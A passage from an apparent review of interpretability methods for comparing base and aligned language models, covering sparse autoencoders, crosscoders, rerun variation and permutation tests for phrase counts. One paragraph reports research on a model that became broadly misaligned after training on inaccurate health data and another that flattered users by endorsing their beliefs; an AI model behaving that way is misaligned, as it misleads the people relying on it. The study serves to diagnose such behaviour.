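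The rest of the effect was spread across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction and the others moved them towards it, so the net reduction was modest. Patching all the neurons in the first group reproduced about 85 per cent of DPO's effect in Llama, 94 per cent in Gemma, and more than the whole effect in GPT-2 and Mistral. These figures are high partly because the selection left out every neuron that pushed the other way. The small share due to the toxic neurons does not depend on this selection, and it is strong evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons explains DPO's effect. These results do not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that the toxic vectors survive training.

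## Comparing the features inside the two models

Sparse autoencoders split each activation into many features, so researchers can compare the two models one feature at a time. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It can also detect changes that cancel out in a difference vector because they point in opposite directions on different texts. The results depend heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder, and some early findings were partly artefacts of that training.

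### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single entry of an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder treats the whole activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that has many more directions than the activation has entries. Each direction is a feature and may correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used dictionaries of 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active for any one token. Their autoencoders process an activation $x$ in four steps:

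1. Encode: compute a score for every feature in the dictionary.
2. Keep the $k$ largest scores and set the rest to zero. The result is the code $z$.
3. Decode: multiply each remaining feature's decoder vector by its score and add up the results. The sum is the reconstruction $\hat x$.
4. Compute the reconstruction error, $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this error small.

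With $W$ for the learned weights and $b$ for constant offsets, the first three steps are

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The toy model's activation for "river" was (1.5, 0.0, 1.0) in the base version and (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) in the aligned version. Suppose a dictionary has five features and no offsets, and each feature's score is the dot product of its decoder vector and the activation.

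| Feature | Decoder vector | Score, base model | Score, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| E | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 1.68 | 1.86 |

If $k$ is 1, the base model's code keeps only D. The reconstruction is 1.8 × (0.8, 0, 0.6), or (1.44, 0, 1.08), with an error of 0.01. The aligned model's code keeps only E, with an error of 0.04.

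### One dictionary for both models

The simplest way to compare the features is to train a dictionary on the model before fine-tuning, then apply it unchanged to both models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* did this with separate SFT runs on four tasks, using 100 held-out texts for most tasks. The starting model was the aligned version of Gemma 3 1B, so the experiment shows the effect of further SFT rather than the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. The table gives the cosine similarity between the model before and after SFT.

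| SFT task | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The toy example shows how activations can stay almost the same while the features diverge. The two activations for "river" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their codes have no feature in common, so the similarity between the codes is 0. A small change put E ahead of D, and the code keeps only the top feature. The Gemma autoencoders use a threshold for each feature instead of a fixed $k$, which also produces abrupt switches. The encoder also subtracts a constant offset, which can remove large shared entries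 that keep the activations' raw similarity high.

In the toy example, D and E point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, so replacing one with the other may have little effect on the rest of the network. A feature similarity of 0.557 therefore doesn't show that nearly half of what the model represents has changed. The study doesn't measure how much feature similarity drops after adding random noise of the same size as the SFT change, which would be a useful baseline.

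The study also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts early layers, because 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the researcher listed the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only show that the researcher found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite conclusion, since the features changed much more at layer 22 than at layer 7 on this task too.

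### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues applied the same method to real pairs of base and aligned models, two pairs each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries on the base models' activations for web text, at three layers per model, then measured how much of the variation in activations the dictionaries failed to reconstruct. Switching from web text to chat conversations increased this by about 5 per cent, more than the further 2 to 3 per cent added by switching from the base model to the aligned one.

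One explanation is that the two models' activations are simply very similar. To test this, the researchers looked only at tokens where the cosine similarity between the models was below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens in web text. On these tokens, they compared the set of active features in the base model, $F_b$, with the set in the aligned model, $F_a$:

$$\frac{|F_b\cap F_a|}{|F_b\cup F_a|}.$$

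The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their account, alignment training mostly changes when existing features fire and how strongly, instead of creating new ones.

In their main example, the researchers compared how the base and aligned versions of Gemma 2 2B respond to harmful requests. For each model, they used the same dictionary to list the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the researchers read the aligned model's features at the last token of the chat template and the base model's at a line break.

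The evidence that features fire in different places is good, although near-duplicate features such as D and E could lower the overlap without much change in meaning. The evidence that training creates few new features is weaker, because a dictionary trained only on the base model would represent a new feature as a mixture of old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error. On the selected tokens, that error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the total squared difference between the two models, which is large enough to contain many features that the dictionary lacks. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by continuing to train the original dictionary after fine-tuning, so that its features can change along with the model.

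### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. The encoder reads the two models' activations for the same token and produces one shared set of feature strengths, $f_j$. Each feature $j$ has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

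$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{aligned}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{aligned}}+b^{\text{aligned}}.$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the aligned model's activations, its decoder vector for the base model should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

$$R_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{aligned}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{aligned}}\|}.$$

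An $R_j$ of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models. A value of 1 means it belongs only to the aligned model, and 0 means it belongs only to the base model. If the lengths are 1 in the base model and 3 in the aligned model, $R_j$ is 0.75. Some studies instead divide the difference in lengths by the longer of the two and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. That version gives 0.83 for the same feature, so cut-offs from different papers are not interchangeable.

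Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms of the features' decoder vectors in the two models formed three clear groups: shared features, and two groups of between four and five thousand features, each specific to one model. For almost all shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in similar directions. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or opposed vectors, and the researchers suspected that these features represented old concepts that the aligned model used in a new way.

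Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later note from the same team (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), reports that such features tend to fire often and mix several meanings. Both notes present preliminary work.

### Why some "chat-only" features were artefacts

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features that seemed to exist only in the aligned model were in the base model too. The cause was the way the original crosscoder keeps its codes sparse. It does not select the top $k$ features but adds a penalty to the training loss, called an L1 penalty:

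$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{aligned}}\|\right).$$

This penalty can remove a weak decoder vector. Suppose a feature always fires with a strength of 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the feature's direction contributes 0.5 to the base model's activations and 2.0 to the aligned model's. A base decoder vector of length $d$ leaves an error of $(0.5-d)^2$ and adds a penalty of $d$. The total is lowest at $d=0$, so the base vector shrinks to zero. For the aligned model, the best length is 1.5. The relative norm is then 1, although the base model's activations contain a quarter as much of the feature as the aligned model's. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

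The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it fires. A base-only feature and an aligned-only feature that fire on the same tokens, each with one vector of length 1, also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. The researchers found such pairs, one feature labelled base-only and the other chat-only, with identical directions.

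To detect both artefacts, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was in the base model's activations. They looked for the multiple of the feature that fits those activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{aligned}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the aligned model gives about 0 for a feature that is truly specific to the aligned model and about 1 for a feature equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be about 0.25. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction and the reconstruction error shows which artefact is responsible, because shrinkage leaves the feature in the error, while splitting moves it into other features of the reconstruction.

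The researchers tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The original type of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the features that contribute most across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalize length. Splitting a feature in two is wasteful under BatchTopK because it takes up two of the limited places. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed.

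A second experiment tested whether these features affect the output. Minder and colleagues added a set of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the aligned model, and measured the KL divergence from the aligned model's normal predictions. From the second to the tenth token of the answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and the other half by 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by the new ratios identified the more effective ones, but ranking them by relative norm did not.

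The corrected chat-only features were easier to interpret. One fired strongly on "When were you scared?", a question about the model itself, and much less on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user, requests to rewrite a text, and instructions about answer length. About 40 per cent fired mainly on the chat template's special tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the aligned model's at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most specific half of the features. This is further evidence that much of an assistant's behaviour depends on the template.

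Over whole answers, the part of the aligned model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than all the crosscoder's features did. The features were much more useful in the first few tokens, where the two models' predictions differ most.

These results are consistent with feature drift. Suppose the base model has a feature for apologies in letters, and alignment training makes it fire at the start of refusals too. On those tokens, the feature is active only in the aligned model, so a crosscoder might learn a separate "refusal apology" feature whose decoder vector for the base model is close to zero. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new places.

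### Variants for other comparisons

A crosscoder can compare two models with different architectures, even though their activations differ in size, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the dictionary in advance into shared features and features that only one of the models may use. Comparing aligned versions of Llama and Qwen, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. The relative norm can't help identify these false positives, because the design forces it to be 0 or 1 for every exclusive feature.

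Narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about cakes, causes changes so small that the features representing them are rarely among the $k$ that the crosscoder keeps. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a second training goal, predicting the difference between the two models' activations from non-shared features alone. They also put answers written by each model into the training text. Their method found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten test models, compared with four or five for standard BatchTopK crosscoders. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show differences where none existed.

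### SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical data with each method. They then trained one crosscoder on each pair of base and trained models, and another on the base, SFT and reinforcement learning versions together.

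Most features were shared in every comparison. SFT produced many features with relative norms above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and some features that were nearly exclusive to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. SFT also damaged other abilities more than reinforcement learning did. On a test of everyday knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after SFT, but only to 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning.

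These crosscoders used an L1 penalty of the kind that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the features that seem unique to SFT may be artefacts. The penalty was the same for both methods, but it could still exaggerate the difference between them. If SFT changes activations more, it will weaken more features so much that the penalty removes one of their decoder vectors, making a moderate change look like a new or lost feature. Repeating the comparison with BatchTopK would test this. The general pattern is still plausible, because in *Sparse but Critical* reinforcement learning also changed far fewer next-token predictions than SFT did.

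The difference may come from the training text rather than the training method. The SFT models learned from another model's reasoning, while the others learned from their own attempts at the same problems. Training on unfamiliar text could create specialised features under either method.

Shi and colleagues also followed the 50 most model-specific features through training. In the SFT run, many stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next, while in the reinforcement learning run there was almost no overlap between checkpoints until near the end. They infer that reinforcement learning keeps exploring new features. A simpler explanation is that it produced so few distinctive features that most of the top 50 were nearly tied, so their order could change easily. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and the researchers note that features from separately trained crosscoders need not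 correspond.

Finally, they looked for features that help reinforcement learning carry over from mathematics to other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests. Turning these features off made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the questions, and amplifying them in the base models corrected 13 to 56 per cent. These numbers are hard to interpret because the base model starts with every answer wrong and the trained model with every answer right, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score or lower the trained model's. Changing an equally large random set of features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

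### Six ways to train on preferences

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with five other methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. They also used crosscoders to find shared features that were rotated, meaning their two decoder vectors differed in direction, or that were weaker after training.

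| Method | What it trains on | Probe for preferred answers | Main change in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The model's own answers, scored by a reward | No improvement | Little change |
| GRPO | The same, with scores compared within a group of answers | Better | A few strong features recruited |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Best | Mostly shared, some new |
| SimPO | Pairs of answers | No improvement | Little change |
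| DPO | Pairs of answers | Worse in Llama and Qwen | Shared features rotated |
| ORPO | Pairs of answers, combined with SFT | Worse in Llama and Qwen | Shared features weakened |

The differences between the methods suggest that aligned models can behave similarly even if they changed internally in different ways. Every method except ORPO changed the average score on a general test of chat ability by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. But this also means the rotated features had little visible effect on that test.

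The weakened features under ORPO may simply reflect damage to the models, since ORPO lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. Sinha and colleagues attribute the probe results for DPO and ORPO to training directly on pairs, and they group SimPO with methods such as PPO that improve a model step by step. But SimPO also trains on fixed pairs, and in this study it used the same pairs as DPO, so their explanation fails.

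The single-feature analysis is also inconsistent. The paper describes a dictionary of 4,096 features but follows features numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132. It reports that one feature's median activation fell by 400 per cent, which is impossible for a quantity that can't be negative. All three models had already undergone alignment training before the experiment, so the study shows how the methods modify an existing assistant. The researchers describe their evidence as diagnostic, not causal.

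### Large changes and causes

A feature can change a lot during training without affecting the behaviour that researchers want to explain. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their alternative to comparing two models is attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular answer. It needs only one model and uses two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not.

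For a feature with decoder direction $d_i$, let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt and $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss, which shows how the answer's negative log-probability would respond to a small change in the activation. The attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\left((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\right).$$

A feature's attribution approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. If one feature is 4 units above its average with a gradient of −0.01, and another is 1 unit above with a gradient of −0.5, their attributions are 0.04 and 0.5. The second feature matters far more to the answer, although the first is further from its average. The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtract the value for the answer without the behaviour. The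 approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's current level and its average.

The researchers applied the method to a model that became broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and to another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they listed the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 whose activation differed most from that of a separate model without the problem. They then steered with every feature on both lists and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For both models, the attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

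The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. It fired on heated political writing and was linked to words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Amplifying it raised the rate of misaligned answers by 53 per cent and the rate of unwarranted agreement by 40 per cent, more than any other feature on either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to be an even poorer guide after broader training, in which a model learns many behaviours at once.

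## Telling a training effect from run-to-run variation

Most of the comparisons so far involve one base model and one aligned model trained from it. Repeating the training with another random seed would have produced a slightly different aligned model, because the seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Some of the measured difference may therefore be specific to a single run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the results of retraining a model several times with only the seed changed. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, since that error bar ignores differences between training runs.

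### Change relative to reruns

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, did this for activations. They applied sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged, to every model. They ran each model on 500 pieces of general text and recorded which features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22. If $z_i(x)$ and $z_j(x)$ are the strengths of two such features at the last token of text $x$, the weight of the connection between them is

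$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_x z_i(x)\,z_j(x),$$

where only the 2,000 largest products for each text count. The 10,000 connections with the largest weights, called edges, form the model's graph $E$. The edge-Jaccard distance between two models is then

$$D=1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}.$$

Suppose each graph keeps only four edges. The base model's graph has A–X, A–Y, B–X and C–Z, and the trained model's graph has A–X, A–Y, B–X and C–Y. The two graphs contain five different edges in total and share three of them, so the distance is 0.4.

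Chen and colleagues trained the base model to call software functions, using SFT, DPO or the reinforcement learning method GRPO. SFT and DPO used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, here 0.37 per cent of the model's parameters. For each recipe, the distances between reruns form a band. A run lies outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

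| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
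| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changed the graph by more than the variation between runs. Each run replaced about 300 of the base model's 10,000 edges, while two runs differed from each other by about 180. With only one run, a researcher could not tell which of the 300 replacements would happen again.

The DPO result is at the edge of its band of run-to-run variation. In an earlier version of the analysis, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from none to two to all four as training got longer, which looked like a steadily growing effect. Chen and colleagues then found that they had built the base model's graph on a different type of GPU from the DPO graphs. Changing the GPU type moved the base graph by 0.037, about as much as retraining the model. When they built all the graphs on one type, the trend disappeared, and they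 withdrew the claim.

Training can have a consistent effect even when a result falls inside the band. GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks from 53 to about 89 per cent, so those models had changed. As a toy example, suppose that training moves every run 3 units in the same direction and 3 more in a random direction of its own, with all these directions perpendicular to one another. Each run is then $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}$, or about 4.2, units from the base model, and any two runs are also about 4.2 units apart. The base model is no farther from a run than another run is, even though every run made the same 3-unit move. Edge-Jaccard distance doesn't follow this geometry exactly, but Chen and colleagues likewise treat results inside the band only as non-detections.

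### Why four reruns cannot give a p-value below 0.2

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Here, "no effect" means that the base model differs from the trained models no more than they differ from one another, so it can be treated as one more run.

With four reruns there are five models, including the base. The most extreme result is that one model is further from each of the other four than any of those four are from each other. At most one model can be the odd one out in this way, and if there is no effect, each of the five is equally likely to be that model. The probability that it is the base model is therefore at most 1/5. With $k$ reruns, the limit is

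$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1},$$

and this argument cannot give a smaller value, however far away the base model is. Four reruns give six distances between pairs, but that doesn't help, because the six distances come from only four models.

Chen and colleagues also report that the main SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations further from the base than reruns were from each other on average. They use this figure only to describe the size of the gap, because converting it into a p-value would require assumptions about how the distances vary. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 without those assumptions takes at least 19 reruns. They later trained 20 SFT runs, and all were outside the band, which gives $p\le 1/21$, or about 0.048.

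Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs SFT and the other four DPO, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/70, about 0.03. This establishes that the recipes differ, but not why, because SFT's learning rate was ten times DPO's.

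### The matched-base control

Repeating a training run cannot show whether the base model already had a property, so a study also needs to measure the base model. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1 per cent of active layer-22 features receive 42.9 per cent of the total edge weight. The figure for the base model, before any reinforcement learning, is almost the same, at 42.7 per cent. Randomly reassigning the weights in the base model's graph gives only about 33 per cent, so this concentration is far greater than chance would produce. A researcher who had examined only the GRPO model could easily have reported it as an effect of reinforcement learning.

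The matched-base control computes the same statistic on the base model, with the same autoencoder and texts. Only the difference between the two models is attributed to training. Here the difference is 0.2 percentage points. The share rose more in the aligned version of Gemma 2 2B, from 34.7 to about 41 per cent, but that model was run on the texts without its chat template, which may explain part of the rise.

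Some statistics can't change. The Qwen autoencoder always keeps exactly 50 features active, so counting active features can't show whether training made the model's activations sparser.

### A changed graph without a changed mechanism

Most of the edges that disappeared after SFT led to a single feature, which fires on numbers, spaces and formatting. The features that lost the most edge weight respond to boilerplate and function words. When Chen and colleagues removed these features' contributions at layer 14, the formatting feature became 4.9 per cent more active in the base model and 5.7 per cent more active in the SFT model. The causal link was therefore no weaker after SFT, so the edges missing from the graph do not show that SFT taught the model to ignore boilerplate.

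They also ran a larger test whose analysis they had fixed in advance. They identified two groups of layer-14 features, one with edges that appeared only in the SFT graph and one with edges that appeared only in the base graph. On 4,816 new texts, they replaced each group's contribution with its contribution on another text and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The SFT-specific features clearly affected the SFT model's output. Replacing them had 12 times the average effect of replacing similar random features, or 3.5 times the median effect.

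If SFT had given the features a new role, their effect relative to the base-specific features should have been larger in the SFT model than in the base model. It was slightly smaller in graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 edges. In graphs of 2,000 edges, the base-specific features had less effect than random ones, so the criteria set in advance ruled out a comparison. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT changed which features are active together, but they don't claim that it changed how the model computes its answers.

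### How far the results extend

The SFT result does not depend on LoRA or on the trained autoencoder. Training all the model's weights with SFT also put every run outside its band, and replacing the autoencoder's directions with random ones gave almost the same separation. But the full set of tests covers only one small model and general text, and the SFT data were only 900 function-calling examples. The change may be the kind of constant bias that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning.

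The GRPO result is even weaker because its five runs differ in length and one used a different reward. These differences widen the band of run-to-run variation and make an effect harder to detect. The results also don't cover long reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Released models rarely come with the reruns needed for this test. The developers of Tulu 3, an aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, published one model after SFT, one after DPO, and two trained further from the DPO model with different reinforcement learning algorithms. SFT moved the graph by 0.33 and DPO by another 0.20, while the reinforcement learning runs moved it by 0.04 and 0.09. Neither of those last two changes is larger than the difference between the two runs, which is 0.10. The stages rank in the same order as in the small experiment, but without reruns of SFT or DPO we can't tell how much of their larger changes would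 recur.

### Dictionaries also vary between runs

The random seed used to train an autoencoder is a further source of variation, which Chen and colleagues avoided by using the same autoencoders for every model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports how much features differ between autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders that keep the top $k$ features varied more than those with an L1 penalty. BatchTopK crosscoders also keep only the top features, so their feature lists may be less repeatable.

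The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Groups of unstable features also tended to cover the same few directions in every run, but each run divided those directions differently among features. A claim that alignment training created one particular feature therefore needs support from a second dictionary trained on the same models.

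### Resampling prompts instead of words

Phrase counts have a similar problem, because a test that treats every word as an independent observation underestimates chance variation. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) compared 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades. By the usual word-by-word test, about 40 per cent of 193,170 different words were significantly more frequent in one decade than in the other. Mildenberger then assigned whole transcripts to the two groups at random, so that no real differences remained. The test should have flagged about 5 per cent of words, but in most of the random assignments it flagged many more.

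Mildenberger's remedy is to shuffle whole texts. When a base and an aligned model have answered the same prompts, a version for paired data works as follows:

1. Compute each phrase's amplification ratio, after adding a small number to both counts so that none is zero.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels "base" and "aligned" on all the answers to that prompt.
3. Compute the ratios again, and repeat from step 2 many times.
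4. For each phrase, count the shuffles in which the ratio was at least as large as the real one. Add one to that count and to the number of shuffles, then divide.

Suppose that the two models' sets of answers are equally long, and that "theremin" occurs 12 times in the aligned model's answers and once in the base model's, all for a single prompt. Half of the coin tosses leave the 12 occurrences with the aligned model, so the p-value is about 0.5. A word that becomes more frequent across hundreds of prompts would still have a tiny p-value. The test assumes that the labels are interchangeable, so researchers should first cut the answers to equal length. Otherwise, a phrase typical of long answers could pass the test only because the aligned model writes more.

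*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because different phrasings of one question are not independent. It adds a useful check by running the complete comparison on two samples from the same model. For phrase counts, any phrase flagged as different between these two samples is a false positive.

### Testing thousands of phrases

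With a threshold of 0.05, testing 50,000 phrases that don't differ would produce about 2,500 false positives. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models' test scores, offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the probability of any false positive, which here requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported phrases. To keep that share to 5 per cent, a researcher could report the 1,000 phrases with the smallest p-values if none of those p-values is above 0.001. Both corrections have to count every phrase tested, not just the interesting ones.

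With $B$ shuffles, the p-value also can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, so reaching one in a million takes at least 999,999 shuffles. The number of prompts limits the p-value too. Mahapatra's 15 essay prompts allow only $2^{15}$, or 32,768, ways to swap the labels, which is enough to test 24 stylistic features but not to search for new phrases among tens of thousands.

Researchers can reduce the number of tests by selecting phrases on one half of the prompts and testing only those phrases on the other half. If they select 40 phrases, the strictest significance threshold is 0.05/40, or about 0.001. The second half also gives a less biased estimate of each ratio, because the top phrases in the first half often rank high partly by chance.

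### Reruns in studies of text

Resampling prompts shows whether a difference between two particular models would hold up on other prompts, but not whether another training run would produce the same favourite phrases. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, had only one released Olmo 3 model for each stage of each line, so their figures for the loss of diversity include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation.

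Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) measured this variation in word frequencies in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the same 1-billion-parameter model three times on the same instructions, changing only the order. A classifier that saw only how often each token occurred in a text identified the right run 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The difference is hard to detect in any one text, but with millions of words from each model, differences this small could become statistically significant. Even a well-designed n-gram test could therefore flag phrases that are specific to one run.

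Other studies have repeated training but scored opinions or biases instead of phrases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in cognitive-bias scores across three seeds, and averaging the runs made the underlying pattern clearer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also used three seeds and found that the typical standard deviation of a political agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. Researchers therefore can't safely use an estimate of run-to-run variation from one model and training method to judge results from another.

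Seeds also matter when researchers sample the answers. *Break Step* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on their own output. When every round reused the same sampling seed, the lexical diversity scores of seven models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third round. With independent seeds, the scores stayed at 0.98 or higher.

No published study seems to compare the difference in phrase frequencies between a base model and its aligned version with the range of differences across reruns. With only four reruns, such a study could not test thousands of phrases separately, because no phrase could have a p-value below 0.2. It could instead compute one distance between the models' overall phrase frequencies, as Chen and colleagues did for graphs, or test a few phrases chosen in advance.

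## Pairing counts and activations with case studies

Phrase counts can show that an aligned model writes differently from its base model, but not why, or whether a phrase suits the places where it occurs. To find out, researchers study individual cases in detail, such as a pair of texts, an odd habit or an altered sentence. They then use the counts to see how typical each case is.

### What a case adds and what it risks

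Reading the text behind an average can change how we interpret it. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how much the Pythia base models copy from their training data, the Pile. For each token a model generated, they found the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the Pile. In text from the 12-billion-parameter model, these runs averaged 6.2 tokens with ordinary sampling and 192 with a wide beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. The second average comes from a single document, so the large gap may not reflect a general effect of the search method. Beam search involves no chance, so the model wrote the same text every time it started from an empty prompt, and that text included 408 consecutive tokens from the Pile.

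Reading the copied passages also showed that many of those from ordinary sampling were software licences and standard code. One 64-token passage from a licence notice occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Copying such a notice word for word is usually appropriate, but the average length of copied passages doesn't distinguish these cases from other copying.

Stylistic habits also have to be judged in context. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring when the situation hardly calls for it. Frequency alone isn't enough to identify one, because a manual repeats technical terms for good reason, and reassurance may suit someone who has just described a personal problem.

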